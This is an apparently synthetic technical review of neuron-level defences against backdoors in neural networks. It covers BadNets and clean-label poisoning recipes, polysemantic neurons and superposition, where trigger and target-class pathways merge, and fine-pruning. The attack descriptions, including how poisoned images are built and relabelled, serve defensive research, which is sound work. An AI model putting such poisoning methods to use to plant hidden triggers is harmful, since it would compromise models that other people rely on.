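# Neuron-level backdoor defences and the problem of polysemantic neurons

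## Backdoors, neurons and polysemanticity

A backdoor is behaviour hidden in a trained neural network that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a pattern, a word or a phrase. The network behaves normally on clean inputs, which contain no trigger. When the trigger is present, the network gives an output that an attacker chose in advance, which for an image classifier is usually one fixed label, the target class. Neuron-level defences try to repair the network by finding and removing the units that carry the backdoor, while leaving the rest unchanged.

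Deleting the units that respond to the trigger works well when they do nothing else, but often they have other functions. They may also help the network recognise ordinary members of the target class, in which case deleting them damages both the backdoor and normal recognition. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks arrive at their outputs, found a similar problem in networks that had not been attacked. They call a unit that responds to several unrelated things a polysemantic neuron.

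### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

The standard example of a backdoor comes from *BadNets*, in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. They copied stop-sign images, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto each sign, changed the label to "speed limit" and trained an ordinary detector on the original images and the altered copies. A poisoned image differs from a correctly labelled stop sign only in the square, so the easiest way to fit both during training is to associate the square with the new label.

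The backdoored detector classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector without the backdoor. The researchers also stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the detector classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker adds triggers to training examples of other classes and relabels them as the target class. The labels are visibly wrong, which can expose the attack. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, trained a classifier on 1,024 examples known to be clean and used it to rank 50,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned, by how badly each label fitted its image. About 20 of the poisoned images were among the 300 worst fits, whereas fewer than one would be expected by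 chance.

Clean-label poisoning avoids the problem by adding triggers only to images that already belong to the target class and keeping their correct labels. When Tsipras and colleagues stamped the trigger on such images without altering them further, attack success exceeded 50% for just one class, even at 25% poisoning. The attack mostly failed because a bird labelled "bird" is easy to classify from its feathers and beak, so the model can learn the class without relying on the trigger. They then made the poisoned images harder to recognise, so that the trigger became the easier cue. They did this either by blending the images slightly towards another class with a generative model or by adding small perturbations computed to confuse a separate classifier. According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), clean-label attacks need more poisoned data than dirty-label ones and still succeed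 less often.

### What the defender has and what a defence must show

An attacker may only be able to slip examples into someone else's training data, or may control the whole training process and supply the finished model. In both cases, the defender considered here starts work after the model has been trained. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes the current form of this situation, in which a user downloads a model from a repository such as Hugging Face and wants to remove any backdoor without spoiling the model for normal use. The user has all the model's parameters but not its training data.

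Defences usually assume that this user also has a small set of clean examples. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) assumes that they come from the same distribution as the training data. A few hundred images is common. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) works with as few as ten per class, but its defender has the easier job of training the model personally. The user knows nothing about the attack, including its target class. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) stresses that a realistic defender does not know which trigger the attacker used, or whether there is one.

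Checking a network's accuracy on clean examples cannot rule out a backdoor. Gu and colleagues ran 90 attacks on a handwritten-digit classifier, each triggered by a single bright pixel, and the error on clean images never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points.

Researchers who plant the backdoor themselves can measure more, and they judge a defence by two quantities. Clean accuracy is the share of clean inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output. In the notation of Tsipras and colleagues, with f for the model, T(x) for image x with the trigger added, y for the true label and t for the target class:

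ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t, given that y ≠ t ]

Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, omit the condition at the end of the formula and include all test images. With ten equally common classes, a harmless model that ignores the trigger and classifies 95% of target-class images correctly would then score at least 9.5% from those correct classifications alone.

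Neither attack success rate (ASR) nor clean accuracy is enough to judge a defence by itself. A sign detector that labels everything a warning sign has an ASR of zero but is useless, while one that the defender never touched keeps its full clean accuracy and its backdoor. Even together, the two measures can mislead when clean accuracy is averaged over classes. In a version of the sign attack that used a picture of a bomb as the trigger, average clean accuracy fell only from 90.0% to 87.1%, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the target class, fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A defence that removes neurons the target class depends on can also lower accuracy on that class, and averaging over many classes will dilute the drop further.

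### Neurons, channels and pruning

A neuron takes the activations x₁, …, xₙ of the previous layer, forms a weighted sum, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function φ:

a = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result a is the neuron's activation. The function φ is usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

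Convolutional networks, the classic design for images, repeat one such computation across the picture. A small block of weights, called a filter, slides over the input and produces a grid of results, called a channel. All units in a channel share the same filter, so backdoor defences generally treat the whole channel as one neuron. The first layer of the digit classifier in *BadNets* has 16 filters of 5 × 5 weights, which produce 16 channels of 24 × 24 activations each.

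Pruning a neuron means setting its output to zero for every input. Setting its incoming weights to zero has the same effect only if the bias is also set to zero; otherwise the neuron still outputs the constant φ(b). If neuron k has activation aₖ and feeds neuron j with weight wⱼₖ, pruning k removes only the term wⱼₖaₖ from the sum in j. In the digit classifier, each of the 32 second-layer filters takes all 16 first-layer channels as input, so pruning one channel disables 25 weights in each filter, or 800 in all.

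Whether pruning neuron k harms accuracy on clean inputs depends on when k is active. Suppose k feeds the target-class score with weight 2, and its activation is 3 on triggered inputs and 0 on all others. Pruning k lowers the target-class score by 6 on triggered inputs and leaves clean inputs unaffected, which is why the earliest pruning defences targeted dormant neurons, those with outputs near zero on clean inputs. Now suppose k's activation is also 2.5 on clean images of the target class. Pruning still lowers the score by 6 on triggered inputs, but it also lowers it by 5 on those clean images. The backdoor and the target class share the neuron, so the clean images will still be classified correctly only if other neurons supply enough evidence for the class.

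### Polysemantic neurons

Even in networks that nobody has attacked, it is common for one neuron to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied this neuron using feature visualisation, which adjusts an image step by step until it activates the neuron as strongly as possible. The resulting images contained recognisable whiskered cat faces, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which suggests that the neuron responds to each of these rather than to a curve or sheen that cats and cars share.

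A polysemantic neuron is one that responds to several unrelated features, where a feature is a property of the input that the network represents. A neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to dog heads facing either left or right is not polysemantic, because the two views are related: both show a dog head. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the idea to 2016 work on "multifaceted" neurons and notes that neuroscientists call the same phenomenon in brains mixed selectivity.

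Polysemantic neurons are very common in language models, though the measurements vary in what they prove. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites a study in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an older language model. The explanations captured more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 of them. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) selected the 30% of GPT-2's neurons with the highest activations for each class of a dataset, and found that the selections for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60%. Random selections of that size would overlap by 30%, so the figure is well above chance, but some of the shared neurons may respond to whatever film reviews have in common. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) adds that a neuron that is active for both river banks and savings banks may be responding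 to the word "bank", which is a single feature.

Polysemantic neurons make it harder to trace a computation through a network. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can examine separately. A defender who prunes either neuron removes all 25 of these connections.

### Superposition: more features than neurons

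*Zoom In* also reported a clue to how polysemantic neurons arise. One of InceptionV1's middle layers has a clean car detector, which responds to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the car feature is spread over a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs. *Zoom In* called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons, and that later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs because the two seldom appear together.

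*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) turned the suggestion into a theory and tested it in very small networks. It treats a layer's activations as a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and each feature as a direction in that space. If feature i has value fᵢ and direction wᵢ, the layer's activations are the sum f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, and a later layer recovers a feature by measuring how far the activations extend along its direction. A layer has room for only as many directions at right angles to each other as it has neurons. In superposition, the layer represents more features than it has neurons by using directions that overlap.

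Take three features in two neurons, a case that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use as a worked example. Space the directions 120° apart:

- w₁ = (1, 0)
- w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
- w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The inner product of any two of them is −0.5. When one feature is active, reading along the other two directions gives −0.5 each, although those features are absent. This false signal is interference. Here it is negative, so a ReLU on the readout removes it. (The two neurons themselves have no ReLU in this example and can take negative values.)

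| Active features | Neuron activations | Readout of features 1, 2, 3 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If only one feature is active, the model recovers it exactly. If two are active, it recovers each at half strength. If all three are active, they cancel, and the activations are identical to those for an empty input.

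Whether the overlapping arrangement is better than dropping a feature depends on how often features are active together. Suppose each feature is active independently with probability p, always with value 1. Giving features 1 and 2 a neuron each and dropping feature 3 produces a squared error of 1 whenever feature 3 is active, or p on average. The overlapping arrangement produces an error of 0.5 when exactly two features are active and 3 when all three are. At p = 0.05, its average error is about 0.004, compared with 0.05 for dropping a feature. At p = 0.5, its average error is 0.56, compared with 0.5, so dropping the feature is better. Interference is therefore tolerable when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

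A network can learn through training alone to represent more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues gave a small network five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and did not represent the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

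The three-feature case also shows how superposition affects pruning. Suppose feature 2 is a trigger and the network needs features 1 and 3. Pruning the first neuron removes feature 1 entirely, while the trigger still reads at 0.75. Pruning the second leaves feature 1 unchanged, but the trigger and feature 3 now produce the same activations, so either one reads as 0.25 of the trigger and 0.25 of feature 3. Pruning either neuron therefore damages a feature the network needs without fully removing the trigger. Erasing the direction w₂ instead removes the trigger completely and leaves the other two features at three quarters of their strength, but the defender has to find that direction first.

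*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) describes this sharing in terms of codes. In the small networks they trained on logical formulas, a feature corresponds to a code, a particular set of neurons that all carry out the same computation. The neurons are polysemantic because the codes of different features overlap. If larger networks work this way, pruning one neuron of a trigger's code would weaken the trigger without removing it, since the other neurons in the code would still compute it.

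### Incidental polysemanticity

Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that features can end up on the same neuron even when there are enough neurons for all of them. Superposition doesn't explain this, because it attributes sharing to a shortage of neurons. They call it incidental polysemanticity because it results from accidents of training.

The argument starts with random initial weights, which by chance give one neuron the strongest link to each feature. Training pushes each link up in proportion to its size, while a penalty on activations (L1 regularisation) pushes all of them down with equal force. Strong links therefore grow and weak ones disappear, until only the neuron with the strongest initial link represents the feature. With m neurons, the probability that two features have their strongest initial link to the same neuron is 1/m. There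 are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n features, so one should expect about n²/(2m) such collisions.

Half of these neurons stop being polysemantic during training. If both features drive the neuron in the same direction, they interfere, and training shrinks their connections to the neuron until it no longer represents at least one of them. If they drive it in opposite directions, the ReLU at the output clips the interference to zero, so training doesn't separate them and the neuron stays polysemantic. That leaves roughly n²/4m polysemantic neurons.

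*Incidental polysemanticity*, an earlier write-up of the same work, tested the prediction in a toy network with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons followed the formula fairly closely. The formula gives 64 in a layer of 256 neurons, a quarter of the layer, and about four in a layer of 4,096, which has 16 neurons per feature. Collisions become rare only when the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features, here 65,536.

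The set-up favours polysemanticity because each training input contained exactly one feature, so the network never had to tell apart two features on the same neuron in a single input. A reader of the post objected that polysemanticity would drop sharply, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes occurred together. The authors agreed that the assumption matters but replied that most pairs of unrelated features co-occur very rarely in practice. They had not measured how much co-occurrence would cause such a drop. They also conceded that L1 regularisation of this kind is not very common, though in the published version they found that noise in the neurons can produce the same result. The experiment establishes that the mechanism exists, but it is unknown how many of the polysemantic neurons in a real classifier arise this way.

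Observing a polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues give a simple counterexample. If two features are each stored in their own neuron and both directions are then rotated by 45°, each neuron responds to both features. The directions are still at right angles, so the features do not interfere. Proving superposition requires showing that the feature directions overlap and that the features can still be read back.

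The possible repairs also depend on the cause. In the rotated case, erasing one direction removes one feature completely and leaves the other intact, whereas under superposition it always removes part of the neighbouring features too. For a chance collision, *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests duplicating the neuron, halving the outgoing weights, adding a little noise to each copy and continuing training, in the hope that each copy ends up with one feature. Superposition leaves no spare room for this, and the usual approach is to estimate the feature directions with a separate model such as a sparse autoencoder. A defender with a downloaded network would need to know which case applies, and the paper leaves open whether the trained weights alone contain enough information to tell.

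## How a trigger reaches the target class inside a network

The backdoored sign detector in *BadNets* labels a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed-limit sign. Some neurons must respond to the square and, directly or through other neurons, raise the speed-limit score. Real speed-limit signs raise the same score, so the two routes must meet somewhere in the network. How easily a defender can delete the backdoor depends on where they meet and what the neurons there represent.

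### Following a triggered image through the layers

A backdoor needs something that detects the trigger, and Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, worked out why ordinary training produces it. They analysed a single neuron with the output

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

The first term is a linear classifier. The second, a squared term, responds to patterns along the direction u, with a strength β learned in training. The data form two clouds of points, one for each class. The attacker takes a fraction of one class, shifts those points in the trigger direction and relabels them as the other class. If u is at right angles to the trigger, training drives β to zero, and the poisoned points can only tilt w, the weights that also separate the two classes. If u points along the trigger, β becomes non-zero and the squared term detects the trigger.

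Seddik and Seddik fixed u along the trigger to keep the mathematics exact. When they trained u by gradient descent along with everything else, its overlap with the trigger stayed between 0.6 and 0.95 of the maximum possible. The detector also lets an attacker poison fewer examples without strengthening the trigger as much. With a hundredth as many poisoned examples, the linear classifier needs a trigger ten times as strong, while the neuron with a detector needs one only about three times as strong.

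The analysis covers a single neuron, so it does not show where the detector forms in a deep network. A detector for a small patch could form early, because the patch fits inside the small region that each unit in an early convolutional layer takes input from. In language models that switch language when a trigger appears, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) located the trigger's representation between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the model.

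Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, compared clean and triggered images layer by layer in image classifiers. At each layer they averaged the activations of clean target-class images, then measured how closely the activations of other images matched that average in direction. They tested six attacks, one of them clean-label, on German traffic signs and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In the second half of the network, the activations of clean target-class images aligned with the average first, and those of triggered images aligned with it only in the last few layers.

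The researchers used this gap to build a detector that flags an image when its similarity to the average is unusually low. Its success at each layer shows how late the merging happens. The table gives the share of triggered CIFAR-10 images that the detector caught in ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network. WaNet's trigger slightly warps the whole image, and IAD's is a pattern that differs from image to image.

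| Layer | WaNet | IAD |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 68.8% | 88.8% |
| 8 | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| 9 (last before the output) | 59.8% | 99.1% |
| 10 (output) | 0.0% | 2.4% |

In the last layer before the output, about 40% of triggered images already passed for target-class images with WaNet, compared with fewer than 1% with IAD. On traffic signs with a *BadNets* trigger, triggered and target-class images had nearly merged by that layer. The detector caught 1.3% of triggered images there, and 99.99% when it used the layers around the widest gap.

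*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) gives distances between activations in the last layer before the output of a CIFAR-10 classifier. The average activations of the nine clean non-target classes were 5.1 to 6.2 units from the average for clean target-class images. Adding the trigger cut these distances to between 1.1 and 1.8 units, which is less than the roughly 2.2 units between a typical clean target-class image and its class average. The published lengths and distances also imply that the angle between the triggered averages and the target-class average is about 10° to 17°, compared with roughly 57° to 72° for clean images of the same classes. Largely the same neurons in that layer must therefore be active for triggered images and for natural members of the target class.

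The trigger seems to have its own path before the routes meet. *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation* (Li, Yu and Yi, 2024) found that backdoor neurons in ResNet-18 tend to connect strongly to backdoor neurons in the previous layer, while clean neurons connect only weakly to those backdoor neurons. *PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) examined the 20% of neurons most important to the backdoor in a four-layer malware classifier. The trigger moved these neurons' activations further from normal with each layer.

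In the final step, the network computes the target-class score as a weighted sum of the last layer's activations, with the same weights for every image. *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* (2023) consistently identified this last layer of ResNet-18 as critical to the backdoor.

Researchers have therefore measured the late convergence, but they infer the early patch detector in an image classifier from theory and architecture. Most of these measurements record only activity, so testing whether the backdoor depends on the neurons where the routes meet requires removing those neurons.

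### Why training brings the trigger and the class together

Poisoned images and natural target-class images have the same label, so training pushes the network towards the same output for both. Suppose neuron k has activation aₖ, adds wₖaₖ to the target-class score and affects no other class's score. If the network currently assigns probability p to the target class for an example with that label, training pushes aₖ upwards in proportion to (1 − p)wₖ and wₖ upwards in proportion to (1 − p)aₖ.

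Neither expression depends on whether the image shows a real speed-limit sign or a stop sign with a square. Training on either kind of image raises the activity of neurons that already have large target-class weights, and increases the target-class weights of neurons that respond to it. If training on natural images has already given a neuron a large weight, the network can fit the poisoned images efficiently by raising that neuron's activity on them.

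However, this pressure acts on the total score, and different neurons can produce the same total. Neural collapse, a pattern researchers have observed in well-trained classifiers, draws triggered images more strongly towards the activations of natural target-class images. In the last layer before the output, the activations for each class cluster tightly around their average, and the output weights for the class align with that average. If collapse were complete, triggered training images would have the same activations in this layer as natural target-class images. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) found that every backdoored model it tested showed weaker collapse than clean models on at least one measure, which suggests that triggered images move towards the target class's activations without fully matching them.

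The same reasoning suggests that sharing should grow with depth. Early layers still hold details that the label does not need, so a trigger and a traffic sign can remain distinct there. With each later layer, fewer steps remain to turn both into the same answer, and at the output they share a single number.

*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) compared the activations of triggered images with those of clean target-class images at several depths. For most attacks, the two were less alike in the 13th and 17th layers than in earlier ones. The exceptions were the IAD and Bpp attacks. Jebreel and colleagues also found that the gap widened through most of the network, so the measurements do not support a steady rise in similarity with depth. Images probably look more alike in the early layers because those layers respond to edges and colours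 that every image contains. The activations of triggered and target-class images then diverge, and they converge only late in the network, at a depth that varies with the attack.

### A three-neuron example

Suppose the target-class score is the sum of the activations of three neurons, A, B and C, each with weight 1. The strongest rival class has a fixed score of 3, so the network gives an image the target label when the sum is more than 3.

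A clean target-class image gives the activations (2, 2, 0) in both networks. A triggered image of another class gives (0, 2, 2) in network one and (0, 4, 0) in network two. The table shows the target-class score after pruning each neuron.

| Pruned neuron | Network one: clean image | Network one: triggered image | Network two: clean image | Network two: triggered image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
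| A | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

In network one, pruning C stops the attack by lowering the triggered score to 2, below the rival's 3, and leaves the clean score at 4. In network two, only pruning B stops the attack, but it also lowers the clean score to 2, so the network no longer recognises the target class.

Before pruning, both networks give both images a score of 4. Their training loss is identical, so minimising it does not favour the network that is easier to repair. *Poison as a Cure* (2019) derived an arrangement like network one for a toy classifier. In that classifier, a third hidden neuron carries the trigger with a much larger weight than the other two. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) showed that an attacker can also deliberately train a network to use the same neurons for clean and triggered inputs.

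Network one also contains a shared neuron, because B is active for both images and pruning it harms the classification of both. Sharing alone therefore does not protect a backdoor. The backdoor survives if triggered images still receive the target label after the defender has pruned every neuron that isn't needed to classify the clean class.

### Clean loss change and backdoor loss change

Li, Yu and Yi scored the neurons of a real network by deleting each one in turn and measuring the effect on two losses:

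CLC(k) = clean loss without neuron k − clean loss of the full network

BLC(k) = backdoor loss without neuron k − backdoor loss of the full network

The clean loss is the average loss on clean images with their correct labels. The backdoor loss is the average loss on triggered images with the attacker's target label. A positive clean loss change (CLC) means that deleting a neuron harms normal classification, and a positive backdoor loss change (BLC) means that deleting it weakens the backdoor.

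In the three-neuron example, an image with target-class score s has a loss of ln(1 + e^(3 − s)), which is 0.31 when s is 4, 1.31 when s is 2, and 3.05 when s is 0. Neuron C in network one therefore has a CLC of 0 and a BLC of 1. Neuron B in network two has a CLC of 1 and a BLC of 2.74.

Plotting CLC on the horizontal axis and BLC on the vertical axis sorts the neurons into four quadrants:

- **First (both positive):** deleting the neuron harms clean classification and the backdoor, so the neuron is shared.
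- **Second (CLC negative, BLC positive):** deletion weakens the backdoor and slightly helps clean classification.
- **Third (both negative):** deletion helps clean classification and strengthens the backdoor.
- **Fourth (CLC positive, BLC negative):** deletion harms clean classification and strengthens the backdoor.

Neurons such as C in network one lie on the boundary between quadrants, and a defender can treat them like those in the second.

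Li, Yu and Yi plotted both quantities across the four blocks of a backdoored ResNet-18. Some neurons fell in the first quadrant, which means they were shared. In the last convolutional layer, however, the neurons with the largest BLC were in the second quadrant. If sharing simply grew with depth, they should have been in the first. In *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Jiang and Yi (2024) made the same plots for shallow and deep layers under six attacks and also found filters with both values positive, which they called hybrid filters.

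CLC may understate the sharing because it averages over all classes. If only one of ten equally common classes depends on neuron B, B's CLC falls from 1 to 0.1, and it could become negative if deleting B slightly helps the other nine classes. A neuron that the target class depends on could then fall in the second quadrant. Computing CLC only on clean target-class images would avoid this.

Deleting neurons one at a time can also miss a backdoor that is spread across many neurons. Harikumar, Le and colleagues argued in *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks* (2020) that many neurons might each carry a small part of a trigger's effect, but they did not measure this. If a triggered score of 4 came from 100 neurons adding 0.04 each, deleting any one of them would leave 3.96, and none would look important. A defender cannot find the combined effect by adding up the individual values, because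 the effect of pruning several neurons together is nonlinear, as Li, Yu and Yi point out.

Reinforcement learning agents also provide evidence against a simple link between a shared outcome and shared neurons. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, trained an agent to reach a goal square while avoiding lava. The trigger was a cross of lava squares, and during training it brought a reward modelled on the one for reaching the goal. The agent learned to walk into the lava when the cross appeared.

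Vyas and colleagues recorded the 256 neurons of the agent's action-selecting network and found that, despite the similar rewards, the most affected neurons responded to the goal and the trigger in statistically significantly different ways. Only neurons without a significant difference responded alike, and that group would also include any neuron that ignored both. The comparison with classifiers is loose because the goal and the trigger call for different movements, whereas a triggered image and a natural target-class image must produce the same label.

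*Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models* (2019) went further and changed the activations. Some units in its backdoored navigation agent responded to the trigger in a way that never appeared in a clean agent. Setting these units' values by hand switched the agent between the user's destination and the attacker's, but did not affect its ability to avoid holes. The backdoor shared the agent's navigation skill but controlled its destination separately.

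### Why clean-label poisoning should favour sharing

Dirty-label and clean-label poisoning differ in which neurons are active while the network learns the trigger. In a dirty-label attack, a picture of a frog with the trigger might be labelled "fish". As *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios* (2023) points out, frog features then have different labels in the clean and poisoned data. In a clean-label attack, the trigger appears on a fish labelled "fish", so fish features have the same label in both.

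When a ReLU neuron outputs zero, no training signal passes back through it. On the frog picture, most neurons that recognise fish output zero, so training cannot easily connect the trigger to them and has to strengthen other neurons that the trigger does activate. On the fish picture, the fish neurons are active, so each training step can strengthen the trigger's connections to them. A clean-label backdoor should therefore be more likely to use neurons that the target class needs.

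Successful clean-label attacks partly undo this effect. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry made their attack reliable by making the poisoned images harder to recognise. This should make the fish neurons less active, so the network should rely more on separate trigger neurons.

In *Temporal Poisoning*, Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026) pruned clean-label backdoors from spiking neural networks, whose neurons accumulate input over time and send a pulse when it crosses a threshold. The inputs were recordings from cameras that register brightness changes at each pixel. The trigger altered only the timing of these events, and the researchers applied it only to target-class recordings. They attacked two network designs on three datasets, then pruned each network's last hidden layer, starting with the neurons that fired least on clean recordings. They stopped once clean accuracy had fallen by four percentage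 points.

Attack success did not change in three of the six cases. It fell by 12, 25 and 28 percentage points in the others, with standard errors of 11, 14 and 27 points over three training runs. Riaño and colleagues' explanation is that the trigger has to use the neurons that clean samples already use, so it never creates an idle neuron for the defender to prune.

The experiment does not isolate that cause. The researchers did not measure which neurons carried the backdoor, and pruning the least active neurons would also miss a trigger neuron that often fired on clean recordings, even if the network did not need it to classify them. They did not run a dirty-label attack for comparison. They also trained each network on clean data before adding poisoned data, which could encourage the network to reuse existing neurons under either kind of labelling.

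Another of their tests suggests that the trigger was not completely hidden among the clean activity. On one of the networks where pruning had no effect, they applied a statistical filter to the firing rates of the same layer. The filter caught every poisoned recording for the most concentrated trigger, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The layer therefore responded differently when the trigger was present, but that difference might come simply from the altered timing of the input and need not be what produced the target label.

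Results on ordinary image classifiers are evidence against the prediction. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Li, Yu and Yi, pruning idle neurons left the clean-label attack with a success rate of 36% and five other attacks with rates between 25% and 76%. Four more selective pruning methods cut the clean-label attack's success rate to between 0.4% and 5.5%, while lowering clean accuracy by one to two points. Li, Jiang and Yi reduced the success rate of a second clean-label attack, SIG, from 99.1% to 1.3%, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.02 points. Correct labels alone evidently do not make a backdoor inseparable from its target class. A direct test would plant the same trigger in the same network with each kind of poisoning, then compare how far the backdoor depends on neurons needed to classify clean target-class images.

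### Two readings of a shared neuron

A neuron like B, whose deletion harms both the backdoor and the target class, may be polysemantic, responding to the trigger and to some natural property of the class as two unrelated features. Or it may represent a single feature, evidence for the target class, which both the trigger and natural images provide. The second case resembles the language-model neuron for the word "bank".

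Li, Jiang and Yi assume something close to the first reading. They treat a hybrid filter as a set of separate backdoor and clean weights, on the grounds that backdoors leave clean accuracy intact. Intact clean accuracy is not enough to show that the weights are separate, because network two classifies its clean image correctly even though its backdoor runs entirely through a neuron that the clean class needs.

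B's activity alone cannot show which reading is correct, because B is active for both kinds of image in either case. Distinguishing the readings also requires the activations of the other neurons in the layer. In network two, one can describe the target class as the direction (1, 1, 0) and the trigger as (0, 1, 0). Setting B's activation equal to A's removes the trigger part, so the clean image keeps its score of 4 and the triggered image falls to 0. A defender who knows both directions can therefore separate the two features, even though they overlap in B. Finding such mixed features without knowing the trigger is a problem for methods such as sparse autoencoders.

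In a third network, the triggered image gives (2, 2, 0), the same as the clean image, so no operation on this layer can treat the two differently. The trigger remains here only as evidence for the target class, and a defender has to intervene in an earlier layer, where the trigger still has its own representation. Both situations can occur in one network at different depths.

An experiment could test whether a layer represents the trigger as a separate feature or as evidence for the target class. It would use target-class images and other images, each with and without the trigger. Adding the trigger to target-class images leaves their label unchanged, so the shift in the layer's activations gives an estimate of the trigger's own direction. The experimenter would remove the trigger's contribution along that direction from all four groups, then measure attack success and accuracy on clean target-class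 images. If the attack fails and the accuracy holds, the layer represents the trigger as a separate feature. If every direction that stops the attack also damages the target class, but an intervention in an earlier layer stops the attack without that damage, the shared neurons represent class evidence. Repeating the removal with random directions would show whether any large enough change has the same effect.

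In *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, adding the trigger to target-class images moved their average activations by 1.9 units. The published lengths imply that this shift has roughly equal components along the existing target-class average and at right angles to it. The component along the average is what one would expect if the trigger supplied extra evidence for the class, and the component at right angles could reflect a separate trigger feature. Without an intervention, it is unclear whether the second component affects the label.

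*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes such an intervention for transformers, a newer design of image classifier. Using knowledge of the trigger, the researchers identified linear directions that represent the backdoor and used them to remove it. This is evidence that those models have a separate trigger feature, at least in the layers where the directions lie. A defender who has only the downloaded model would still have to find the directions without knowing the trigger, a problem the researchers leave to future work.

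## Pruning neurons that stay idle on clean inputs

The earliest pruning defence deletes dormant neurons, whose outputs are near zero on clean inputs. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg developed it in *Fine-Pruning* (2018) from an observation about backdoored sign detectors.

Gu and colleagues averaged the activations in the last convolutional layer of a backdoored traffic-sign detector, first over clean images and then over triggered ones. Three groups of neurons were active only when the trigger was present, and the trigger did not affect the others. They then retrained the detector on Swedish signs and amplified these three groups. Accuracy fell from 61.6% to 45.1% on triggered images and from 74.9% to 68.3% on clean ones. The larger fall on triggered images suggests that the neurons helped cause the backdoor behaviour and were not just active alongside it.

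Gu and colleagues found that a few first-layer filters in their digit classifiers appeared to respond specifically to the trigger, which gives some visual support to the idea of an early trigger detector. They found no such filters early in their sign detectors. They suggest that the sign detectors needed several layers to detect the trigger because the signs, and therefore the triggers, appear at many sizes and angles.

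### The pruning rule and its three phases

Liu and colleagues inferred that a backdoor occupies spare capacity in the network. Finding dormant neurons requires only clean inputs, so the defender can look for this capacity without knowing the trigger. For N clean validation inputs x₁, …, x_N, the average activation of neuron k is

āₖ = (1/N) · [aₖ(x₁) + … + aₖ(x_N)]

The defence then works as follows:

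1. Compute āₖ for every neuron in the chosen layer.
2. Prune the remaining neuron with the lowest average.
3. Measure clean accuracy again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until accuracy falls below a limit set in advance.

Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer, reasoning that later layers represent features more sparsely and that pruning there has a larger effect. The defender only has to run the network on clean examples, without any training.

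Pruning passes through roughly three phases. It first removes neurons that neither clean nor triggered inputs activate, which affects neither clean accuracy nor attack success. It then removes neurons that only triggered inputs activate, so attack success falls while clean accuracy holds. Finally, it removes neurons that clean inputs activate, and the defender stops when clean accuracy drops.

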